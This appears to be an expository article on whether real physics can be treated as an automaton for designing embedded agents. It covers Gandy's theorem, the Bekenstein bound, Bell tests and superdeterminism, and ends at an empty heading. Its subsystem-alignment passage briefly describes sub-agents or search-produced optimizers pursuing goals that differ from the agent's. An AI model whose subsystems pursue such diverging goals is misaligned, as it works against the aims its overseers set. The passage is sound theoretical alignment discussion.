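# Can real physics be modelled as an automaton for designing agents? Locality, continuous values and nondeterminism

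## The claim, the four problems and the kinds of automaton

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. A person or a robot is made of the same kind of matter as its surroundings and obeys the same physical laws, but most mathematical theories of rational choice describe a chooser who acts on the problem from outside. To study the difference, researchers often use very small invented worlds, commonly automata. An automaton is a system with a set of states and a rule that gives the next state, or the possible next states, from the present one. Researchers can specify such a world completely, including the agent, so no part of the agent is exempt from the rules.

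Whether the lessons carry over depends on how much the physical world resembles an automaton. In August 2019, lemonhope (2019) gave a brief opinion in a LessWrong forum post, *Creating a Proper Space to Design and Test Embedded Agents* (now headed *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*): "Real life is maybe basically an automaton". lemonhope's reason is that almost all effects are local, since waves and particles travel no faster than light. lemonhope also has two reservations, that the rule taking the world from one moment to the next is nondeterministic and that physics uses real and complex numbers where a toy world uses a short list of symbols. lemonhope is unsure whether either matters for designing agents ("I don't know if any of this makes a big difference"), and adds that the four standard problems of embedded agency are all still there.

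The claim is a guess supported by one reason. It takes up one paragraph of a post proposing a test environment in which small programs compete for money. Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, lists the post among those that attendees of a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wrote in a single day. Still, anyone who draws conclusions about real agents from toy worlds relies on something like this claim.

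### Agents inside and outside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) named the four problems and introduced them with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself. Alexei is a dualistic agent, which means he is outside his environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives an environment program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable,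 so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

Emmy, the other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is an embedded agent, made of the same stuff as her environment and obeying the same laws. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can inspect and alter herself, and her parts can go wrong. Each of these complications suggests a problem.

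**Decision theory.** To choose, Emmy must compare what would happen under each action open to her, although she will take only one. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the world's. It looks for proofs of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y", takes the 5 if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10. Suppose it proved "if I take the 5 I get $5, and if I take the 10 I get $0". It would then take the 5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because "I take the 10" would be false and a false premise implies anything. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, an agent that can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. Given enough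 time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

**Embedded world models.** Emmy cannot store an exact copy of her world, because the copy would have to include Emmy and the copy itself. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of hypotheses, one of them true, and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, but Emmy's list may not include a true hypothesis. Size is only part of the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate, however large it is.

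**Robust delegation.** An agent that can improve itself or build a successor has to rely on something more capable than itself. People do a mild version of this when they plan a route before visiting a new city but not each step, and trust their later selves with the rest. If a formal agent trusts a successor because it trusts the output of its own reasoning, Löb's theorem leads it into inconsistency. If it trusts the successor for no reason, it can put off a task forever, because its future self can always do it.

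**Subsystem alignment.** An agent usually has to split up a hard task, and the subsystems that handle the parts may end up pursuing their own goals. An agent that builds houses might start a sub-agent that cares only about stairs and so has no reason to leave money for a roof. Such a subsystem can also arise by accident, when a search through a rich enough space of solutions returns an optimizer whose goal differs slightly from that of the search.

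Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four problems as separate. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts, and a world much larger than Emmy may contain other copies of her, which rules out any simple account of where her outputs go.

### Automata and the Game of Life

The definition of an automaton given above is so loose that Newton's planets, sampled once a second, satisfy it. The claim would be nearly empty if that were all lemonhope meant, but the appeal to locality suggests something closer to a cellular automaton. This is a grid of identical cells, each with finitely many states, all updated at once by one rule that depends only on nearby cells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, virtually any such system can be specified by four things: the lattice of cells, the finite set of states, the neighbourhood that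 affects each cell, and the transition rule. There is no action at a distance, so an event ten cells away can affect a cell only through the cells between them.

The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised after long experiment with different rules. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, presented it as a pastime for a large checkerboard and a supply of flat counters. Each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step:

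- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive;
- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive;
- every other cell is dead.

Players call three live cells in a row a blinker. Each end cell has one live neighbour, the middle cell, and dies. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. Every other dead cell nearby has at most two and stays dead. The row therefore becomes a column, and by the same reasoning the column becomes a row again at the next step.

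```
start     step 1    step 2
. . .     . # .     . . .
# # #     . # .     # # #
. . .     . # .     . . .
```

A deterministic rule allows exactly one next state. A nondeterministic rule allows several without giving them probabilities, while a stochastic rule gives each possible next state a probability. Under a reversible rule, every state has exactly one predecessor, so no information is lost.

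Life is deterministic, but it is not reversible. LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life* describes each generation as "a pure function of the one before", but two different grids can lead to the same next generation. For example, an empty grid can follow either another empty grid or a grid with a single live cell, which dies. Because Life merges histories in this way, theorems that E. F. Moore and John Myhill proved in the early 1960s guarantee that some other patterns have no predecessor, so they can occur only in a starting grid.

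These terms are narrower than lemonhope's. Quantum mechanics, as physicists normally use it, assigns probabilities to outcomes, so a physicist would call its measurement results stochastic, where lemonhope says "nondeterministic". The difference matters to an agent, which cannot calculate an expected payoff from a list of possibilities without their probabilities. Neither of the two reservations excludes physics from the wider family of automata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes automata with probabilistic rules, cells that update at different times, or cells that hold real numbers. Chance and continuity do make physics different from Life, but it is an open question how much of that difference an agent would notice.

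### Digital physics and good-enough models

Some people have held that the resemblance is exact. Cellular automata began in the 1940s with John von Neumann, who wanted to design a machine that could copy itself and, at Stanislaw Ulam's suggestion, tried to do so on a grid. His version used 29 states per cell. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed in a 1967 paper, and then in the 1969 book *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space"), that the universe itself is a computation, possibly on a cellular automaton. Edward Fredkin of MIT independently reached a similar view, named the field "digital physics", and later stated the view as the Finite Nature hypothesis, that every physical quantity, including space and time, will turn out to be discrete and finite. His colleague Tommaso Toffoli added a practical argument. Physicists describe nature with differential equations, then divide these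 into discrete steps and round the numbers so that a computer can handle them, whereas an automaton would not need this conversion. Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) brought the idea to a wide public and suggested that one simple program might underlie all known laws.

Physicists have not settled the matter. There is no agreed derivation of today's continuous physics from a cellular automaton, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and some physicists argue that quantum mechanics fits a continuous world even better than classical physics did. But "the universe is an automaton" and "an automaton is a good enough model" are different claims, and either could be true without the other. Engineers simulate fluids with particles hopping on a lattice and recover the large-scale flow of a continuous liquid, and nobody concludes from this that water is a grid. In the other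 direction, suppose there really were cells at the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ centimetres. An agent a metre tall would be some 10³⁵ cells high. It would never observe a single cell, and its practical situation might look nothing like life on a checkerboard. So designers of agents can mostly leave Zuse's question to physicists. (The logician Robin Gandy did ask which physical assumptions would confine a machine to computable behaviour, and that line of work makes the resemblance precise.)

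### Two readings and a test

"Good enough" in lemonhope's paragraph could refer to either of two purposes. The weaker claim is that the four problems still exist in real physics. The stronger claim is that a design that works in an automaton also works in real physics.

The weak reading looks fairly safe. None of Emmy's four complications involves a grid, a clock or a finite list of states. Demski and Garrabrant's stated objection to AIXI is that it has to be far bigger than the world it learns about, not that the world might be uncomputable. If physics is continuous and random, Emmy is still inside the world and too small to model it in full. The weak reading could fail, though, for the part of decision theory that concerns predictors, which are parts of the world that forecast an agent's choice and act on the forecast. That part would have no application if physics made agents unpredictable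 enough. As lemonhope points out, ordinary life suggests that agents are predictable enough, since some of our hardest decisions are hard because other people are predicting us.

The strong reading is much more doubtful, because two worlds can share a problem but differ in its solution. For example, suppose two rock-paper-scissors players can predict each other better than chance. Each wants to falsify the other's prediction, which creates a version of the liar paradox. Game theory's solution is for each player to choose each move with probability one third. This works if the players have a source of randomness that their opponent cannot predict. A stochastic rule can provide one, but a deterministic world may not if the opponent can read every cell and compute fast enough.

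Computational universality does not by itself close the gap. Life is universal because suitable patterns can store data, carry signals and act as logic gates. It can therefore run any computation, including any agent that is a program, and Paul Rendell later built an explicit Turing machine in it. But universality only means that a system can compute certain functions. It doesn't determine how long the computation takes, how much room it needs, or what happens when a stray pattern crashes into the machinery. These vary from one physics to another, and a design for an embedded agent has to account for them.

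One way to test both readings is to change one feature of the world and see what happens to the problem. The feature matters if changing it makes the problem appear or disappear, changes the right answer, or breaks a design that worked. If the problem disappears in real physics, that is evidence against the weak reading, while a changed answer or a broken design is evidence against the strong one.

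Precision might fundamentally change a problem. If one cell could hold a real number, its infinitely many digits could encode the state of an entire infinite grid, and the simple argument that Emmy is too small to store her world would need new support. Noise is more likely to break designs. A program that occupies a million cells in Life can be built without any means of repair, because cells in Life never flip by accident. In a world where each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping by accident at each step, the same program would suffer an average of one error per step.

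The features can't always be separated. Real-valued cells, for example, also remove the limit on how much information a region can hold, so a result that seems to be about continuity may really be about storage. The four problems also don't all have the same answer. Noise that breaks the million-cell program can leave the five-and-ten problem unsolved. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten choice can still find the bad proof when it reasons about that 95% case.

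## Physical assumptions that make a world a cellular automaton

A world needs more than locality to be a cellular automaton. Robin Gandy, a student of Alan Turing, worked out the other conditions in 1980 while trying to prove that no machine can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. (A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of instructions and an unlimited tape.) The physical Church-Turing thesis extends this claim to every physical system. It is much broader than the logicians' Church-Turing thesis, which is about what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Many well-defined functions cannot be computed by any program. One example is the halting function, whose value for input i is 1 if the i-th Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. If the physical thesis is true, no device will ever compute these functions.

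*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) lists three versions of the thesis. The strongest is that every physical aspect of every real system is computable. A weaker version is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system, and the weakest covers only the functions that physical computers compute. Nobody knows whether any of them is true.

*The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) restated Gandy's argument as a short theorem about regions of space and then adapted it to quantum theory. One advantage of starting from physical assumptions is that experiments can refute them, as *The principle of a finite density of information* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2023) points out. A single signal faster than a stated speed limit would refute the assumption of that limit. Refuting the physical Church-Turing thesis itself would require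 showing that some machine behaves in a way no program can reproduce.

### Five hypotheses and a proof

The theorem concerns ordinary three-dimensional space, in which every region has a set of possible states. It has five hypotheses:

- Homogeneous space: a region keeps the same set of possible states wherever it is, and the world evolves in the same way if everything starts out shifted to one side.
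- Homogeneous time: the rule that takes the world from one moment to the moment T later is the same at all times.
- Bounded density of information: a region of finite size has only finitely many possible states.
- Bounded velocity of information: for some fixed time T, the state of any region at time t + T depends only on the state, at time t, of that region and everything within distance 1 of it.
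- Quiescence: every region has a blank state. At the start all of space is blank except for some finite region, and at every later time the non-blank part is still finite.

The Game of Life satisfies two-dimensional versions of all five hypotheses, with dead cells as the blank state. Gandy's theorem is that under these hypotheses, given the initial state, the state of the world at time kT is a computable function of the whole number k.

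The proof first divides space into unit cubes and labels each cube with three whole numbers. Because density is bounded, each cube has finitely many possible states, and because space is homogeneous, those possible states are the same for every cube. Because of quiescence, only finitely many cubes are non-blank at any time. A finite list of those cubes and their states therefore describes the whole world, and a single whole number can encode the list.

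Because time and space are homogeneous, the same rule applies at every step and to every cube. By the velocity hypothesis, the next state of a cube depends only on the cubes that lie at least partly within distance 1 of it, which are the cube itself and the 26 around it. The rule can therefore be written as a single table, with a row for each combination of states that the 27 cubes can have, giving the next state of the middle cube. With two states per cube, the table would have 2²⁷ rows, about 134 million, compared with 2⁹, or 512, for Life. Any finite table is computable, because a program can contain it. The program finds the state of the world at time kT by applying the table k times to the non-blank cubes and their neighbours.

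The first four hypotheses make the world a cellular automaton, and the fifth, quiescence, gives it a starting state that a program can store. The theorem guarantees only that a program exists. The table may be unknown, and the program may be too slow to use. The result still matters for the theory of agents because AIXI, the ideal agent of the previous section, considers only computable environments, and a world that satisfies the five hypotheses is one of them.

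### Worlds that lack one hypothesis

The theorem needs all five hypotheses. For each one, Arrighi and Dowek describe an uncomputable world that satisfies the other four. They use a set U of whole numbers for which no program can decide membership, such as the numbers that encode Turing machines that halt.

Letting a cell hold any whole number removes the limit on density. At each step, every non-blank cell replaces its number by a fixed rule. Counting from n = 0, the n-th member of U becomes 2n, and the n-th number outside U becomes 2n + 1. For example, if U began with 2, 3 and 5, and the numbers outside it began with 0, 1 and 4, the rule would turn 2, 3 and 5 into 0, 2 and 4, and it would turn 0, 1 and 4 into 1, 3 and 5. An experimenter can find out whether a number is in U by writing it in a cell, waiting one step and checking whether the result is even. The rule is the same everywhere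 and always, and no cell affects any other. This construction needs infinitely many states, because a program can reproduce any finite table but not every infinite one.

This example removes the limit on velocity and gives each cell just three states: blank, 0 and 1. When a block of cells lies between two blanks, with 0 or 1 in its first cell and 1 in each of the next i cells, the rule flips the first cell if i is in U and otherwise leaves the block alone. To test whether 5 is in U, an experimenter writes a 0 followed by five 1s. One step later, the first cell holds 1 if 5 is in U and 0 if it is not. The rule's table is no longer finite, because the first cell's next state depends on the length of the whole block, which has no upper limit.

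The other three cases are simpler. If space is not homogeneous, the i-th cell in a row can flip its contents exactly when i is in U. If time is not homogeneous, all the non-blank cells can flip at step i exactly when i is in U. Without quiescence, the starting state can be an infinite row of cells that encodes U, and the rule need not do anything.

All of these worlds have the answers to an unsolvable problem built into their laws or their starting state. There is no sign that physics is like this, and the examples show only that four of the hypotheses do not rule it out. Such a world would also be of limited help to an embedded agent. With the number-swapping cell, an agent could find out whether any ordinary program halts. It could not do the same for programs that use the cell themselves, because Turing's argument applies to those too, so it still could not reliably predict itself.

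The limits on density and velocity are often needed together. Arrighi and Dowek consider how much information can leave a wire in a given time. That amount is whatever fits in the stretch of wire a signal can cross in that time, so it is finite only if signals have a top speed and the stretch holds a finite amount of information. Both limits are also needed to rule out a computer with infinitely many processors that all send results to one server within a given time. Without a speed limit, its builder could place processors of equal size farther and farther away. Without a density limit, the builder could fit them all nearby by making each one half the size of the last.

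### The quantum version

Quantum theory contradicts the density hypothesis. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in any of infinitely many states α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. But a measurement of the qubit has only two possible results, and nobody can retrieve more than one bit from a single qubit. Arrighi and Dowek therefore limit the number of possible measurement results instead of the number of states.

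Entanglement causes a less obvious problem. In the classical proof, the next states of all the cubes together make up the next state of the world, but quantum states do not combine in this way. If two qubits are in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, each on its own behaves like a fair coin, and the two results always match. In the state (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, each still behaves like a fair coin, but the results always differ. Knowing everything about each qubit separately is therefore not enough to tell which state the pair is in.

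Homogeneity carries over to the quantum case unchanged, and so does quiescence, except that the blank states must be pure, which among other things means that a blank region is not entangled with anything else. The other hypotheses become:

- Finite dimension: the states of a finite region form a finite-dimensional vector space, so a measurement of the region has finitely many possible results.
- Restricted scalars: amplitudes come from a finite extension of the rational numbers, which means fractions together with a few extra numbers such as √2 and i, and whatever ordinary arithmetic makes from them.
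- Causality: the density matrix of a region at time t + T depends only on the density matrix, at time t, of the region and everything within distance 1 of it. (A region's density matrix gives the probabilities for every measurement on that region alone.)
- Unitarity: the evolution is linear, reversible and keeps total probability at 1.

The scalars must be restricted because even a finite-dimensional state can hold infinite information. For example, the digits of an amplitude could record which Turing machines halt. Michael Nielsen observed that if some physical process kept producing qubits with such an amplitude, an experimenter could measure many of them and estimate the digits one after another. Arrighi and Dowek's choice of numbers is stricter than necessary, since other sets of computable numbers would also work. In a world with discrete space and time, their choice limits little, because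 it allows all the amplitudes that a universal quantum computer needs.

This form of causality permits entanglement across any distance, because the correlations in Bell's theorem carry no usable message and so do not break the speed limit. But it determines only the future of each region separately, and the proof needs the future of the whole. Arrighi and Dowek therefore rely on an earlier theorem by Arrighi, Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner, which shows that a causal and unitary evolution always breaks up into local operations. The construction gives every cell a spare copy. For each cell, it runs the evolution one step in one direction, swaps the cell with its spare, and runs the evolution back. Influence travels only a short way in one step, so the net effect involves only the spare and the cells nearby. These local operations, together with a final round of swaps, reproduce the evolution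 of the whole world. Because the world is homogeneous, they are all the same finite matrix, which a program can apply to the finitely many cells that are not blank. The state at time kT is therefore again a computable function of k.

The theorem fails without unitarity. The counterexample uses a stochastic rule, so it bears on lemonhope's worry about chance. Under this rule, every cell that holds 0 becomes a fair coin toss, and the coins from two such cells match if the distance between them is in U and are independent otherwise. The probabilities for each cell depend on that cell alone, so no message travels between cells. Yet an experimenter who runs the world many times and compares the coins can work out whether a given number is in U. So in a stochastic world, a speed limit on what affects each region does not guarantee a local rule. Arrighi and Dowek suspect that the problem is the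 definition of causality, which is notoriously hard to state for random processes. The problem does not arise in a toy world where each cell tosses its own independent coin with computable odds.

### Idealised machines outside Gandy's class

Gandy's version of the theorem covered "discrete deterministic mechanical" devices. He gave four principles for them. The one that limits how they change, local causation, is based on the physical ideas that parts have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed. In *Physical Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir accept the theorem but argue that the principles leave out some machines that are discrete and deterministic by any ordinary standard. Several of their examples solve the halting problem by finishing infinitely many steps in finite time.

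The simplest is an accelerating Turing machine, which takes a minute for its first step, half a minute for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. It writes 0 on a reserved square, then simulates a program and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program halts. After two minutes the square shows whether the program halts. This machine needs parts that move arbitrarily fast, so it violates bounded velocity, one of the five hypotheses. A design that Davies published in 2001 keeps to a fixed signal speed. Each machine performs one step of the simulation and then builds a smaller, faster copy of itself to perform the next. The infinite series takes up little more room than the first machine, but it requires matter that can be divided forever without changing its properties, which violates the hypothesis of bounded density.

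In a third example, two ordinary Turing machines print on the same tape, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s. If the gaps between their steps follow an uncomputable pattern, the sequence on the tape can be uncomputable too. Copeland and Shagrir imagine a universe in which this timing is a brute fact, perhaps because one machine stands in a special place. Gandy's principles do not cover such timing, but Arrighi and Dowek's version excludes it because it would require laws that vary across space or time.

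General relativity provides the hardest case. Some solutions of Einstein's equations, known as Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, contain a path on which a traveller's clock runs forever, yet the entire path lies in the past of an event that someone else reaches in, say, a minute. A computer sent along this path simulates a program and signals the other person if the program halts. If no signal has arrived after a minute, the program never halts. Both parties use ordinary digital equipment, and nothing travels faster than light. According to Copeland and Shagrir, the setup conflicts with Gandy's idea of determinism, which requires every state to follow from the one just before it. The conclusion "no signal came" has no such predecessor, because the travelling computer has no last step. The initial state still fixes the outcome, which physicists would normally call deterministic.

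This is a good objection to Gandy's claim that his principles cover every discrete deterministic machine. It doesn't affect Arrighi and Dowek's version of the theorem, which assumes flat space and a single clock for the whole world, but it shows that the assumption of a single clock matters. Copeland and Shagrir consider it an open empirical question whether real physics allows any of these machines. *Practical intractability* (2012), a critique of the search for such machines, defends Gandy's principles as constraints that relativity and quantum mechanics place on real machines.

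Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, calculated how much extra computing time an observer can gain through relativity once quantum effects are included. In flat space, the observer must accelerate to age less than the computer, and an accelerating observer feels heat (Unruh radiation). If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, the speed-up α over a time τ on the observer's clock satisfies ln α ≤ πTτ, in units where the constants of nature equal 1. They found similar limits in many other spacetimes, including the Malament-Hogarth ones. At room temperature, the limit on α still grows by a factor of e about 10¹⁴ times per second, so it is no practical constraint, but the speed-up is always finite and the halting problem stays unsolved. Borsten and Kim assume an observer with a body and set aside observers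 made purely of information, who could travel as a light signal, so their result leaves a gap that would matter if the agent were a program.

### How much information fits in a region

Of the five hypotheses, bounded density has the least secure place in physics. Relativity made a top speed for information into a basic principle a century ago, and physicists know its value. The best physical argument for a limit on density comes from black holes. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed that an object of total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

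I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For an object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of 10 cm, E = mc² gives about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. If the bound holds, a robot of that size is literally a system with finitely many states, although their number, 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10⁴², is too large to be of any use to its designer. Bekenstein, in *Black holes and information theory*, puts the limit for a compact disc at about 10⁴⁰ bits, compared with the 10¹⁰ or so that engineers could then store on one.

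Bekenstein's simplified argument for the bound relies on the principles that a black hole's entropy depends on its surface area and that the total entropy of the world, including that of black holes, never decreases. If the object falls into a black hole from just the right distance, the hole radiates energy E during the fall and ends up with its original mass, so its own entropy is unchanged. The radiation must therefore have at least as much entropy as the object had. The radiation's entropy is roughly E divided by the hole's temperature, which is inversely proportional to the hole's size. A hole a few times wider than the object is large enough to swallow it whole, so the object's entropy cannot exceed some constant times RE/ħc. The simplified argument leaves the constant uncertain, and 2π comes from Bekenstein's original argument.

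The limit rises with energy, so it caps the information in a region only if the energy is also capped. Gravity caps the energy, because too much of it in one place collapses into a black hole. This leads to a much looser limit, the holographic bound, which depends only on surface area and is about 10⁶⁸ bits for an isolated sphere with a radius of 10 cm. Gandy's proof needs only a finite number, so either limit is enough.

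Physicists have argued about what the Bekenstein bound covers. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes how hard it is to define R and E for quantum fields. In some confined fields the energy is negative, which violates the bound. Bekenstein (2005), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, limits the claim to complete systems whose own gravity is weak, and explains why several supposed counterexamples obey it. Horacio Casini later proved a precise version in quantum field theory, which compares the entropy of a region with that of the same region when empty. But entropy relative to empty space is not obviously the same as stored data, and Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the usual reading "folklore rather than established fact". They tested it on messages from a stationary sender to an accelerating receiver. Ordinary bits and qubits obeyed the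 bound, but zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource useful for tasks such as checking whether two states are the same, obeyed it only when Hayden and Wang restricted the sender as well as the receiver. An agent that keeps its memory in ordinary bits has little to gain from this exception.

The principle also has an everyday version. Every student learns that a caliper is good for only three or four digits. In Newton's physics, though, the distance between its jaws is a real number, so someone could record an endless string of digits by setting them at exactly the right distance. Arrighi and Dowek find it surprising that nobody turned the student's lesson into a principle of physics. *Indeterminism, causality and information* (2020) presents an argument for such a principle, which it credits to the physicist Nicolas Gisin: storing a bit takes a physical system, and every physical system takes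 up space. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) disagrees and holds that no evidence could settle the matter. It argues that the digits of a particle's position are not stored at the particle, because a different choice of coordinates can turn the same position into a simple fraction.

That objection works against counting the digits of a single coordinate. It is weaker against the caliper, where the information is in a ratio of lengths that no change of units can simplify. Arrighi and Dowek also argue, more modestly, that if predicting a region for one second required unlimited information about its surroundings, nobody could apply the law unless they could safely round that information off. When rounding is safe, a finite table can model a region well even if the region's true state has infinitely many digits.

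## How well known physics meets those assumptions

Signals in the physical world have a maximum speed, as they do in a classical cellular automaton. But measurements of widely separated entangled particles are more strongly correlated than any such automaton allows. Modelling physics as an automaton therefore requires using quantum cells, accepting hidden influences that travel faster than light, or denying that experimenters can choose what to measure independently of the particles.

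### Bell's theorem as a game

The physicist John Bell proved the underlying theorem in 1964. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2002), in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science*, presents it as a game for two cooperating players, usually called CHSH after the initials of four physicists. Alice and Bob agree on a strategy and then move too far apart to communicate. A referee sends a random bit x to Alice and another, y, to Bob, and each sends back a bit. They win by giving different replies if x and y are both 1, and by giving the same reply otherwise.

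Alice's strategy consists of two replies, a₀ for x = 0 and a₁ for x = 1, and Bob's consists of b₀ and b₁. To win every time, they would need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. The three equations make all four replies equal, which contradicts a₁ ≠ b₁. So any fixed strategy fails for at least one of the four equally likely pairs of questions and wins at most 75% of rounds. Tossing coins doesn't help, even if Alice and Bob toss them together beforehand, because each outcome picks out a fixed strategy, and an average of win rates that are each at most 75% is also at most 75%.

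The same limit applies to any local classical automaton. If the players are far enough apart, x and the players' common past can affect the cells that determine Alice's reply, but y is too far away to affect them in time. A stochastic rule doesn't change this, because it only adds coin tosses. The argument also assumes that the questions are independent of the common past.

Players can do better if they share two entangled qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Each player measures one qubit at a chosen angle, and the results match with a probability equal to cos² of the difference between the angles. Alice uses 0° for x = 0 and 45° for x = 1, while Bob uses 22.5° for y = 0 and −22.5° for y = 1. For three of the four pairs of questions, the angles differ by 22.5°, so the replies match with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 85.4%. When both questions are 1, the angles differ by 67.5°, and the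 replies differ with the same probability. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum strategy wins more often. Each player's two possible replies are still equally likely, so neither player can use the qubits to send a message.

Early experiments agreed with quantum theory but had loopholes. In some, the detectors missed many particles, so those they caught might have been unrepresentative. In others, the stations were so close together that a signal at light speed could have passed between them in time to affect the results. In 2015 Hensen, Hanson and colleagues at Delft University of Technology closed both loopholes at once, using two electron spins in diamonds 1.28 km apart. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with its spin, and the two photons met at a third station. A certain pattern in the detectors there showed that the spins had become entangled, and the team counted every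 round with that pattern, whatever happened next. Random number generators chose the measurements, and each laboratory recorded its result within the 4.27 microseconds that light takes to travel from one to the other.

This worked only about once an hour, so the team collected just 245 rounds in 220 hours. They won 196 of them, or 80%. The best classical strategy would have about a 3.9% chance of doing so well, so the result was suggestive but not overwhelming. Later that year, photon experiments in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, reduced the corresponding chance to less than one in a million. So no local classical automaton, deterministic or stochastic, can reproduce these results if the choice of measurement is independent of the particles.

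### Wolfram's long-range threads

Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* tries to avoid this conclusion with hidden connections. In its model, space is a network of nodes, and a deterministic rule repeatedly replaces small pieces of the network with other pieces. When two particles collide, "threads" may form between them and remain after the particles separate. The threads bypass ordinary space but contain too few connections to carry a message. Wolfram also wants to keep relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of distant events. The rule must therefore satisfy causal invariance, which means that the network of causes and effects must be the same whatever order the updates happen in.

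Aaronson showed that these aims conflict. If Alice and Bob answer at distant places at nearly the same time, some observers see Alice answer first and others see Bob answer first. So there must be one order of updates in which Alice's reply is final before any update touches Bob's question, and another in which Bob's reply is final before any update touches Alice's question. By causal invariance, the replies are the same in both orders. Neither reply can therefore depend on the other player's question, and the 75% limit applies. If the threads do help Alice and Bob win more games, the outcome depends on the order of updates. The argument also works for random rules, as long as the rule always acts on one definite network and not on a probability distribution or superposition of networks.

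Todd Rowland, an employee of Wolfram's, replied that a single update might stretch along the thread and include both measurements, so that neither came first. Aaronson answered that such an update would also conflict with relativity, because some observers would see this one event happen at two different times, and those who saw it happen only once would have a privileged point of view.

The argument is convincing against a model meant to respect relativity exactly, but it does not rule out a grid with a hidden preferred frame. The Game of Life already has a preferred frame, because a single clock updates every cell at once. A grid with extra long-distance wires could match the quantum players' win rate, but it would not be local, and its inventor would have to explain why nobody can send messages along the wires.

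In 2020 Wolfram proposed a "multiway" model, which follows every possible order of updates at once. The 2002 book had excluded such models. A state in this model is a collection of networks, so Aaronson's argument no longer applies directly. But Wolfram and his collaborators have not yet derived the probabilities of quantum mechanics in a way that physicists generally accept.

### Superdeterminism

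Gerard 't Hooft keeps a deterministic automaton and gives up the independence of the questions. His 2016 book, *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, relies on the fact that quantum mathematics can describe an ordinary machine. For example, a wheel might click from position 0 to 1, to 2, and back to 0. If each position is a basis vector of a quantum system, a click is a matrix that permutes the vectors, and every such matrix is unitary. The system has three evenly spaced energies, and its energy states are superpositions of the positions, although the real wheel is always in exactly one position. 't Hooft thinks the world is an enormous machine of this kind. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2017), he suggests that physicists may lack the data that would turn quantum probabilities into definite predictions.

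Bell's theorem does not rule out a local, deterministic automaton if the choice of measurement is correlated with the hidden state of the particles. 't Hooft argues that the two can be correlated because the experimenters and their random number generators are part of the same automaton. Physicists call this view superdeterminism. Science News' *Maybe classical clockwork can explain quantum weirdness* describes his proposal as tracing all causes and effects back to the beginning of the universe.

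One of 't Hooft's examples shows how much correlation he needs. Let a and b be the angles of two polarising filters, and let c be a hidden polarisation that both photons carry from their source. Suppose that the probability of each value of c is proportional to

|sin(4c − 2a − 2b)|,

and that a photon passes its filter if c is within 45° of the filter's angle. The two photons then do the same thing with probability cos²(a − b), exactly as quantum theory predicts. If either filter angle is averaged out, all values of c are equally likely. So c is independent of each filter taken alone and depends only on the pair.

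Critics regard this as a conspiracy, because an experimenter could set the filters by almost any means. In 2018 Rauch and colleagues set them using light that had left two quasars 7.8 and 12.2 billion years ago, and still found the quantum correlations. Any common cause of the settings and the results would have to be at least 7.8 billion years old. A broader objection is that superdeterminism undermines experiments in general. A drug trial is informative only if the coin tosses that assign patients to groups are independent of the patients' health.

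't Hooft replies that nobody can change a setting and leave everything else alone. In a deterministic world, a different setting requires a different past, all the way back, and nothing guarantees that the photons would still be in the same state. This explains how independence could fail, but not why it should fail by exactly the amount needed to imitate quantum theory while leaving drug trials unaffected. Discover's *A Theory of Everything That Explains Away The Paradoxes of Quantum Mechanics* notes that nobody has observed the hidden laws at work, and 't Hooft has acknowledged that his construction has unsolved mathematical problems. But in a 2025 interview with Scientific American, summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Nobel Laureate Says Quantum Mechanics Is on The Wrong Track*, he still called the standard interpretation "nonsense" and urged a return to deterministic models.

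### Quantum cellular automata

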